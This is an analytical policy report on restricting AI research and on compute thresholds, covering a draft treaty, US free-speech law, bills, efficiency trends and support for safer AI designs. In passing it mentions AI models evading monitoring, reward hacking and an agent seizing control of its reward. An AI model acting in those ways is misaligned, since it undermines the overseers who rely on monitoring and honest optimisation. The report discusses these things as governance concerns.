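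The exemption covers research but does not lift the separate limits on training. A medical model that needed more than 10^24 operations to train would still require special permission, which the agency could grant for activities it considered safe. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on the agency's approved list, while smaller runs could use any technique that Article VIII did not restrict.

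#### Checking and enforcement

Each country would need a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. Penalties would have to be severe enough to deter. A footnote suggests that governments might even consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

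Inspectors could interview researchers, track their job changes and work inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would be entitled to asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the leading models. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, compared with about 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences.

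Scher's later paper lists 28 possible measures. Laboratories could register their plans in advance or submit papers for review before publication, and an AI system could check their code for new training methods. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations and leave deliberate violators without an excuse. Checks on large training runs may be the most useful. A team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need many more to exploit it, and inspectors at a monitored data centre could look for unfamiliar methods in the code.

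Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort spent on leading AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, improvements that now take a year would take at least ten years. That would give governments much more time to adjust the limits on computing power, even though some people would break the law.

### Four projects under the draft

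Scher and colleagues do not work through individual cases. The four verdicts below are this report's own reading of their text, and the treaty's officials might decide differently.

A model that predicts the shapes of proteins would almost certainly be lawful, because it serves drug discovery, which the draft names as a permitted field, and does nothing to make other systems more generally intelligent. It could still need special permission because of its size. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, would have needed permission because it took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train. If the team invented a network design that made language models much cheaper to train, it could continue the protein research but would have to report the design, and the division could prohibit it from publishing the design.

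Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of more efficient training methods, even when a researcher tests one only on a small model. The test might be far too small to need approval as a training run, but its status under Article VIII depends on what the method could do for general-purpose AI. A method that cut the cost of training tenfold would very likely be prohibited, while one that saved 5% might be lawful because the saving is not dramatic. The researcher cannot know the saving before running the experiment, and a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one. A cautious laboratory would ask the division first, but the division would also have to guess how large the saving would be.

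A coding agent for ordinary software is the hardest case. A company that only wrote instructions and tools for an existing model would probably not be restricted, because it would not be training anything. Training the model to program better is riskier. The same skill is useful for building AI, so the improvement might count as an advance in general capability even if the company called software an application. Scher suggests that a future agreement might allow no more than 5% of a model's training data to be code, and might set a maximum score on tests of AI research. Such rules would make it difficult to build a good coding agent, whatever its customers used it for. Under the present draft, training such an agent would most likely be controlled research, and the division would probably prohibit it if the agent became good at AI research.

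An interpretability study, which examines how a trained model works internally, would probably be lawful. It fits none of the four categories, and understanding a model does not by itself make the next one more capable. But the article has no explicit exemption for interpretability or other safety research. If the study found that half of a model's layers did almost nothing, developers could leave those layers out and train the next model more cheaply. The division might therefore restrict publication, even though the researchers only wanted to understand the model.

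The division can judge the protein project by its purpose, which is easy to see. To judge the other three, it would have to predict what other people could do with the results, which Scher acknowledges is inherently difficult.

### Code and papers as protected speech

A US law implementing Article VIII would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat laws that classify AI research as secret or require licences for AI models. MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* presents this analysis as a starting point for later work, because the subject is outside the expertise of its governance team.

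The leading case on code began with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules at the time treated encryption software as a military item, so Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to share it. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the department refused permission for both the source code and an academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and in the 1990s a federal district court held that both were protected speech.

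The Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for Bernstein in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion. Two other appeals courts have since agreed that the First Amendment can protect code, according to Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* The protection is limited because code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and the government has more freedom to regulate those functions.

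Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, because nobody uses them to communicate with another person. This is awkward for Article VIII, because the short descriptions of better training methods that it is meant to suppress are also what a court is most likely to protect.

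Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, distinguishes rules that depend on the content of speech from rules that are neutral about it. A ban on papers about efficient training depends on content, so to defend it, the government would have to show that it served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

#### Stopping publication in advance

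American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, forbidding publication rather than penalising it afterwards. Mark and Scher argue that labelling research as secret would not itself be a prior restraint, but an order preventing its publication would be.

The government's burden of proof in such a case is very heavy. In 1971 it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court. Under the test that Mark and Scher draw from that case, the government must prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It would struggle to prove this about a paper on efficient training. Any harm would come later, after other people had adopted the method, combined it with other methods and trained a system that proved uncontrollable. Even if expert warnings of extinction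 are sound, they may not show that one particular paper will cause it.

#### Vagueness

Even a law that did not restrain publication would have to be clear. Constitutional due process requires that people be able to tell from a criminal statute what it forbids, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when a law affects speech. For licensing schemes, Mark and Scher cite rulings that require clear standards and reject "unbridled discretion" for officials.

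Phrases such as "materially advance toward ASI" and "general cognitive capabilities" would be easy to challenge as vague, because a scientist could read the text carefully and still not know whether an experiment was legal. Congress could reduce the problem by criminalizing only the techniques on a published list, and by protecting anyone who had followed written advice from the regulator. But violators could learn from the list which techniques the government considered most powerful, and the list would not cover techniques that nobody had thought of.

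#### "Born secret" nuclear data

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It treats all data about making or using atomic weapons as restricted from the moment the data exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule applies even to a private citizen who works out a weapon design without seeing any government document.

Only one court has directly considered whether born secrecy is compatible with free speech. In 1979 a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal district judge ordered it not to. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the information, so no higher court ruled on it. Born secrecy has survived largely because hardly anyone has challenged it in court.

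The comparison with AI is weak in other ways too. The judge in 1979 had no doubt that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities. Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even one of extinction. Nuclear weapons research also began as a government project at restricted sites, whereas AI research is already spread across companies and universities, and a useful result may be only a few lines of code.

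Other secrecy laws cover less. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar inventors from disclosing the contents of their patent applications, but a researcher can avoid it by not applying for a patent. Export rules can require a licence before someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, opposes export controls on language models for similar reasons, arguing that they would threaten free expression without making the public safer.

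The president probably could not create an AI secrecy system alone. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher see no existing law that gives an agency this authority over AI research. Ordinary federal rulemaking is also slow. It can include two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with a public comment period of one to six months between them. The treaty's director-general could change the boundary of restricted research in a day, but an American agency might need most of a year to follow. To keep up, the agency would need Congress to exempt it from much of this procedure, or it would have to rely on exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs.

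### Funding conditions and licences

A government can avoid many of these problems by restricting funding and computing hardware instead of papers. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by restricting the publication and funding of research. Funding is much easier to restrict under American law, since nobody has a general right to a research grant. An agency could decline to support work on more efficient training, or require its grantees to register large experiments. These measures would influence universities but have little effect on companies that fund their own research.

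A licensing requirement for large experiments would cover companies. Mark and Scher consider licensing much easier to defend than secrecy, provided the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Scientific American's distinction between writing code and running it supports this approach. An engineer who publishes a training method is communicating, while a company that runs it on ten thousand chips is mostly operating machinery. American courts have upheld controls on exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions and on code for making untraceable guns.

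According to another Lawfare article, however, AI laws could fail in court unless legislators are careful about exactly what they regulate. A licence based only on the amount of computation would be legally safer than one based on a model's subject matter or opinions.

Licensing is easier to defend in court because it restricts less. Half of the innovations that Scher discusses took about 10^21 operations or fewer to develop, a tenth of the amount at which the draft treaty's monitoring begins. Researchers could keep making and publishing such discoveries, but they would need permission to test them at large scale or use them to train a leading model. The draft's list of approved techniques for larger training runs works similarly, and an American legislature could adopt it without censoring any papers. However, the published methods would accumulate, and anyone who later obtained enough unlicensed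 chips could use them all at once.

### Safety research and secrecy

A common objection to research controls is that they would stop work that might make advanced AI safe. Safety research and capability research often produce the same methods. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Under a strict reading, Article VIII could prohibit the next technique of this kind because it would also make AI more capable.

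Scher and colleagues answer that the halt is meant to give safety research time to catch up. Their plan has a later stage in which the world directs its resources to making superintelligence safe, and the agency could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations. They also argue against building stronger AI to do the safety research, because early general AI might be unable to solve the problem and people might be unable to trust its answers.

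This is a good answer for studies of existing models, which the treaty would allow people to keep running. It is less convincing for problems that appear only in more capable systems, since nobody could build one to study. An amendment could guarantee that safety research is never put in a category stricter than "controlled", so that researchers could proceed under supervision and the division could withhold a dangerous method without ending the project. This would be better than exempting all "safety research", because companies would give that name to whatever they wanted to do.

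Critics also expect a ban to drive research into secrecy. Today, much AI research appears in public papers and code repositories, where outsiders can follow it. If publication became a crime, the people who continued would hide their work, and governments would know less about the state of the field. Scher also warns that governments could use the controls for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

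Scher responds to concerns about secret research by arguing that few researchers would continue at all, since most obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. A hidden project would also have to recruit rare experts, any of whom might report it. Scher is less confident about projects that no longer need experts. Once AI systems can do the research, a hidden data centre could continue it with hardly any staff, so inspectors would have to find the chips.

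## Limiting computing power

Chips are easier to find than research ideas, and a limit on computing power does not require anyone to judge which ideas matter. If enormous computations are the only known way to make powerful general AI, a cap on computation obstructs every known route. Suppose again that two of ten lines of research would each lead to general AI. If both need a great deal of computing power, the cap would slow them even if no one knew which two they were. Harmless work on modest hardware could continue.

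Hardware is also easier to inspect than software, which *Keep the Future Human* describes as almost free to copy and easy to move across borders. Advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive, and so hard to manufacture that governments would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies to verify a limit. The chips could also help enforce it. Many phones already block the installation of software that their maker has not approved, and similar features in an AI chip could report its location or restrict which other chips it connects to. A regulator could also license a fixed number of operations, after which the chip would stop until it received new permission.

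These features would have to withstand stronger attacks in a data centre than in a phone. A phone's security protects the owner against a thief, whereas a regulated chip would have to resist its owner, who could keep it in a locked building for years and hire engineers to tamper with it.

The argument also applies only to known approaches to general AI, and an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips. Limiting computation therefore still relies on a guess about how general AI will be built, but that guess covers many more possibilities than a guess about a particular algorithm.

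### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers the model adjusts as it learns. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations.

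The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, the training run took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An inspector could check this figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. If 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would take 69 days. A developer that reported a tenth of the true figure would have to explain why the chips had run for 69 days instead of about seven.

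For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all its parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The formula also omits most of the computation used in reinforcement learning. Companies rarely publish how many attempts their models made at each task, so outsiders' estimates for recent models can be badly wrong.

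### Aguirre's proposal

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a full regulatory scheme based on computing power in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), at levels that match or exceed the best humans. Systems that combine all three are the most dangerous, so the scheme regulates a system less strictly if it lacks one of them.

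A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but too weak to do much damage, and a very capable general model may only answer questions, without acting on its own. Under the proposal, developers of such systems could claim a "safe harbour", meaning that a victim would usually have to prove fault. A developer whose system was autonomous, general and highly capable would face strict liability, and its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Judges could also order a dangerous project to stop.

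However, customers can add a property that a model lacks. They can make a passive model much more autonomous by connecting it to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and then carries out that step. To address this, Aguirre proposes joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full damages from any of the responsible parties. This would give the model's developer a strong reason to control what customers build with it, though such control would be nearly impossible for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

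The limits on computing power sit behind these liability rules as a backstop. Keep the Future Human gives four starting figures, which regulators could adjust:

| | Total computation | Speed of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must report | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^18 operations a second |
| Hard cap | 10^27 operations | 10^20 operations a second |

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so the speed threshold for reporting corresponds to about 1,000 of these chips and the cap to about 100,000. Reports would at first be good-faith quarterly estimates. Eventually, each model output would come with cryptographic proof of the computation behind it.

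Aguirre intends the caps mainly to prevent runaway superintelligence. Computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Aguirre concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent a disruptive form of AGI unless it is set quite low. The liability rules and a licensing system would have to deal with human-level AI. A government that adopted only the caps, because they are the easiest part to measure, would leave out most of the protection against AGI.

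### Thresholds in existing law and in bills

Lawmakers have mostly used computing power to decide who must report or submit to tests. The table compares two laws in force with two proposals in Congress.

| Law or bill | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 operations in training | Notice to the European Commission, plus duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
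| California's SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations in training | A public report before release and reports of critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework |
| S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (proposed) | 10^26 operations in training | Compulsory participation in a federal testing programme, with no release until the developer complies and fines of at least $1 million a day |
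| Data-centre moratorium, from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (proposed) | 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled equipment, or AI work "at scale" | A halt to construction and upgrades until Congress passes further laws |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but a developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does pose such a risk. SB 53 includes no such power to designate smaller models. S. 2938 goes further than either law, because its testing programme in the Department of Energy could demand a model's code, training data and weights. None of the three forbids training larger models, whereas the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work above 10^25 operations.

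The March 2026 draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) uses power and cooling criteria rather than a count of operations. It covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and that either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. If each H100 and its supporting equipment need about 1.4 kilowatts, 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 chips. At the speed assumed for Llama, those chips could train a model to the EU's threshold in about three weeks.

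Existing data centres could keep operating, so the bill would limit the growth of computing power rather than the size of any model. The halt would last until new laws required federal approval of AI products, protected workers from displacement, shared the industry's wealth, and gave local communities a veto over new sites, among other conditions. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the halt. Most of these conditions have little to do with general AI. Congress could satisfy the labour and environmental conditions without making a dangerous model any less likely. It could also prolong the halt long after dealing with the danger because it failed to agree on electricity prices.

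The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. This is meant to stop construction from moving abroad.

The right threshold is disputed. In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of its ideas were reasonable if they applied only to companies at the true frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so smaller developers would bear costs that rich companies can absorb more easily.

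That burden depends on what the rule requires. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and sustains the speed assumed above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. A company that can pay for such a run can afford to notify a regulator, but a long testing programme might be a serious expense.

### When a proxy stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, examines how legal rules that rely on proxies can fail. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a proxy for safe driving. It forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it easily, so the errors may be worth accepting. Misspecification occurs when the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, either because the drafters chose it badly or because technology has changed since.

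The closest precedent in the article is American control of supercomputer exports. Officials wanted to keep rivals from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 they defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Commercial computers soon passed that speed, so the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996. By the end of 2000 it had reached 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure.

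By the late 1990s, raising the limit could no longer fix the rule, because buyers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could exceed the limit by buying enough machines that were each below it, yet the government kept measuring single machines until 2006.

A computing threshold for AI can become both too strict and too loose over time. Cheaper hardware lets ordinary developers exceed it with models that are no longer remarkable, while better methods give models below it capabilities that its drafters meant to regulate. As a small example of how quickly this happens, the article cites the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

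### The evidence from Claude

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence of such a gap on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress: better methods that reach the same capability with less computation.

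According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the figures include both reinforcement learning and the initial training on text. California's definition counts both, so most of these models would fall outside it, as they would under S. 2938. Anthropic may still have duties under SB 53 because of its largest models. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" allows for the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. A threshold that covers a company's best model may still be useful, but the drafters of a 10^26 threshold probably did not expect record-setting models to fall below it.

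Kaplan's figures also weaken part of Sacks's objection. If most Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them, rather than a factor of a hundred. Outsiders had little way of knowing this. In the same reply to backslashN, Nesov lowered an earlier guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations.

#### How fast a threshold ages

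In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the results of many different tests on one scale of capability and compared them with the computation behind each model. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability costs 10^26 operations today, its cost after *t* years is

10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

The required computation falls to 10^25 when 6^*t* equals 10, after 1.29 years, or about 15 months. It falls to 10^24 about 15 months later. With the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, each tenfold fall would take about 25 months.

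At the sixfold rate, inspectors would soon have to look for the ever smaller groups of chips that worry Scher and colleagues. At the speed assumed for Llama, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 16,000 H100s six months, and a facility that size would be hard to conceal. A run of 10^25 would need 1,600 for the same period, and one of 10^24 only 160.

Efficiency gains also weaken Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations. At sixfold a year, efficiency rose about 23-fold between March 2025, when Aguirre published Keep the Future Human, and December 2026. A developer that stayed within the cap could therefore build in late 2026 what would have taken 2.3 × 10^28 operations when he chose the number. The essay anticipates this and accepts that a lower limit may become necessary, or that computation may eventually stop being a useful measure.

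One reason for caution about the sixfold rate is that the benefit of some improvements depends on scale, as Scher noted about research on few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Someone with 160 hidden chips might therefore gain less than the average rate implies. This problem should affect the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 less, because both runs are large.

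The rate may also be rising. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports this finding and METR's view that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change. Capability also depends on how much computation companies use, so efficiency has not necessarily sped up by the same amount. But if the sixfold efficiency gain took six months instead of a year, the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall tenfold in under eight months, and American agencies usually need longer than that to change a rule such as a computing threshold.

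backslashN considers Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computing power. A proposal called Plan A would publish advances in algorithms, assuming that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if a small unmonitored cluster is already enough. Nesov thinks this depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If the model Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26, and matching the stronger Fable 5.2 would take more. Those inputs are Nesov's guesses, and nobody outside the companies knows how much computation the most dangerous abilities now require.

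### Computation after training

Training thresholds do not count the computation that a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve a harder problem if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning, tries several solutions, or works with other copies of itself. A company can therefore make its system more capable without training a larger model.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, that is about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning take less than 10^18, which is negligible compared with training. But a company that ran the model for tens of trillions of tokens, perhaps by having thousands of copies do AI research, would use as much computation as it had used for training, and none of it would count towards the EU's threshold or California's.

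Aguirre's cap on speed is meant to cover this by applying to a system of connected networks, so a thousand cooperating copies would count together. But it is hard to decide where one system ends. A company could divide its agents into ten groups, each below the limit, and have them exchange results through a shared file. Restricting which chips can connect would help, but agents could still make progress by exchanging results as researchers do by email, which requires much less data than training does.

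Small models can also benefit from computation done elsewhere. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's ability with little training computation. The AI Act's recitals say that the count should include computation used to generate artificial training data. A developer that owns both models can measure it, but a regulator will struggle to do so when a developer obtained the text from a competitor's product.

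### Training at many sites

Training normally happens in one data centre, or a few closely linked ones, because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data. But engineers have found ways for groups of chips to work independently for longer between exchanges. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold, so the run showed that the technique works but not that it can replace a large data centre.

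A law that counts total operations still applies to a distributed run, but it is harder to enforce because an inspector who sees one site may find nothing unusual there. A law that regulates sites may not apply at all. The moratorium bill combines the capacity of a single owner's buildings if they stand on one site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". A court would have to decide whether a fibre-optic cable makes two distant buildings "connected". If it does not, a company could avoid the power limit by building ten separate 19-megawatt facilities, though the phrase about AI work "at scale" might still cover them. The clusters that defeated the supercomputer controls exploited the same weakness.

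Developers can also split a training run into successive stages. One company could stop just below a threshold and sell the model to another company, which would continue the training. California's law prevents the simplest version of this by counting the computation used to train the original model together with the computation a developer uses to train it further.

### Making thresholds last longer

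#### Lowering the number

A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability has to fall as methods improve, by a factor of six every year at the rate estimated by Ho and colleagues. Legislators could write a schedule into the law, for instance dividing the limit by six each January unless a regulator decided otherwise. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure without a new Act, while in California a state department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

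A falling limit would gradually cover ordinary work, including many large narrow models, such as the protein model ESM3, by the time it reached 10^24. Political pressure is likely to push the limit up, because critics such as Sacks want thresholds that apply only to the leading companies. Those companies may use more computation each year, so a threshold meant to cover only them would have to rise. Legislators need to choose between these two aims before they choose a number. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts and officials can tell when the number no longer serves it.

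#### Adding other triggers

A law could combine computation with other measurements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold made sense because a biological model might be dangerous at a much smaller size.

How the triggers combine matters as much as what they measure. If any one of them is enough, the law misses fewer dangerous systems but burdens more harmless ones. Requiring a developer to meet all of them, as California does with computation and revenue for its heavier duties, has the opposite effect. A company below the revenue threshold would escape those duties even if it trained an exceptionally dangerous model.

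In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as another trigger. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Better algorithms lower it, as does more computation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR researcher who, speaking personally, considered it much better than computation alone for this reason.

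Kaplan's data show a serious gap in a limit on loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The reasoning model o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first, because loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The limit might also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal.

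Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with measurements of its ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI contributes to research. Independent auditors would work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also prefers thresholds based on capability to limits on computation, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Companies that have become unusually efficient with computation have a commercial reason to favour capability thresholds, but the data support their position. But capability tests bring back the problems of hidden ability and of testing only after a system exists.

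#### Using computation as a first filter

The advantage of computation over all these alternatives is that a regulator can know it before training begins. A developer has to reserve chips and electricity months ahead, so a regulator can ask who is planning a run of 10^25 operations and what precautions they intend to take.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, argue that a threshold should not be an end in itself and should come with a way of updating it. Under this approach, crossing the threshold would lead only to a notice and a closer look, and any stricter duties would depend on test results. The AI company Cohere objects in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. The approach largely answers this objection, because the developer of a harmless large model would face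 only some paperwork and a round of tests.

Setting the threshold too high is a more serious error when it is used as a filter, because a dangerous model below it would never be tested. That favours a low threshold with light duties over a high one with heavy duties. Given Kaplan's figures, 10^25 is a much safer filter than 10^26, but it too will soon be too high if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year. A regulator could also test a sample of smaller models each year. If any of them matched the abilities that had justified the threshold, that would be direct evidence that the threshold was out of date.

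## Promoting safer kinds of AI

Governments can also encourage developers to build safer kinds of AI by offering them money, contracts or lighter legal duties. This avoids most disputes about free speech and secret research, because nobody has to stop working. But officials still have to judge which designs are safer and whether work on them would bring general AI closer.

### Differential technological development

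Differential technological development means speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom reasoned that even if society cannot prevent a technology forever, it may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, defences against molecular nanotechnology should exist before many countries can use it to build weapons. The principle does not always favour slowing AI. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that it might be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people control nanotechnology.

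*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. It distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it. Its main example of a replacement is low-emission energy, which governments have promoted over fossil fuels. In AI, a tool for inspecting models would be a safety technology, software that repairs security flaws would be a defence, and a narrow medical model could replace a general assistant in a hospital. The paper found that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters because general-purpose AI is already widely used.

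A project helps if it brings safety methods forward by more than it brings general AI forward. Suppose general AI is three years away and adequate safety methods are five years away, a gap of two years. A grant that brings both forward by a year leaves the gap unchanged. If it brings safety forward by 18 months and general AI by six months, the gap shrinks to one year. If it brings safety forward by a year and general AI by 18 months, the gap grows to two and a half years, even though the grant funded real safety research.

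*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) objects that countries may be unable to coordinate well enough to carry out the principle. This is a serious objection to delaying dangerous technologies, but a single government can fund safety research without other countries' agreement. Delay and safety research do work better together. In the economic model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), harms can be harder to mitigate once a technology operates at large scale, so slower growth gives protective research more time and an easier problem to solve.

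### McGinnis's case for funding

In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) made an early argument for support instead of prohibition. He wanted the US government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI with human-like cognitive ability that will not decide on its own to harm people. He argued that friendly AI could also help prevent dangers from other AI systems if it stayed ahead of them.

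McGinnis thought such AI was feasible because machines need not share human motives. Evolution favoured animals that put their own welfare first, but AI does not have to come from a similar process. He thought the more likely danger was indifference to people, which programmers could fix by making the system give weight to human values. Cohen and colleagues later argued that a strong agent could seize control of its reward, which is a good reason to doubt that the fix is so easy.

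McGinnis preferred grants to prizes because the government could not define friendly AI clearly enough to know when someone had won. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would select projects, as panels do for medical research at the National Institutes of Health. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. In a later Law & Liberty article, *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, McGinnis also proposed green cards for foreign doctoral students in computer science who passed security vetting.

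One of McGinnis's arguments against bans also weakens the case for these grants. McGinnis wrote that scientists could not keep a promise to avoid dangerous research because they cannot easily predict which discoveries will advance AI. The grant panels would have the same difficulty, and their mistakes could be harmful, since McGinnis wanted projects that would advance AI as well as make it safe.

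### Bundles of narrow services

Supporters of this approach disagree about which designs deserve help. Aguirre prefers tools that lack at least one of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes a related alternative, arguing that society could get the benefits of general AI from a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a contract and another might check the translation. When customers needed something new, a development service would build another component.

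Drexler thought building AI from separate components was safer because no component needs long-term goals. A translation service finishes when it delivers the text, so it gains nothing by acquiring money or avoiding shutdown. Buyers can test each component on its own task, and developers can train checking systems separately from the systems they check, so that the two are less likely to share errors.

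The weak point is whatever connects the services, because a program that calls them in a loop can act as an agent even if each service is narrow. The development service is also a form of automated AI research, which is the capability that most worries supporters of a ban. Drexler accepted that AI would speed up its own development in this way, but expected people to direct the process.

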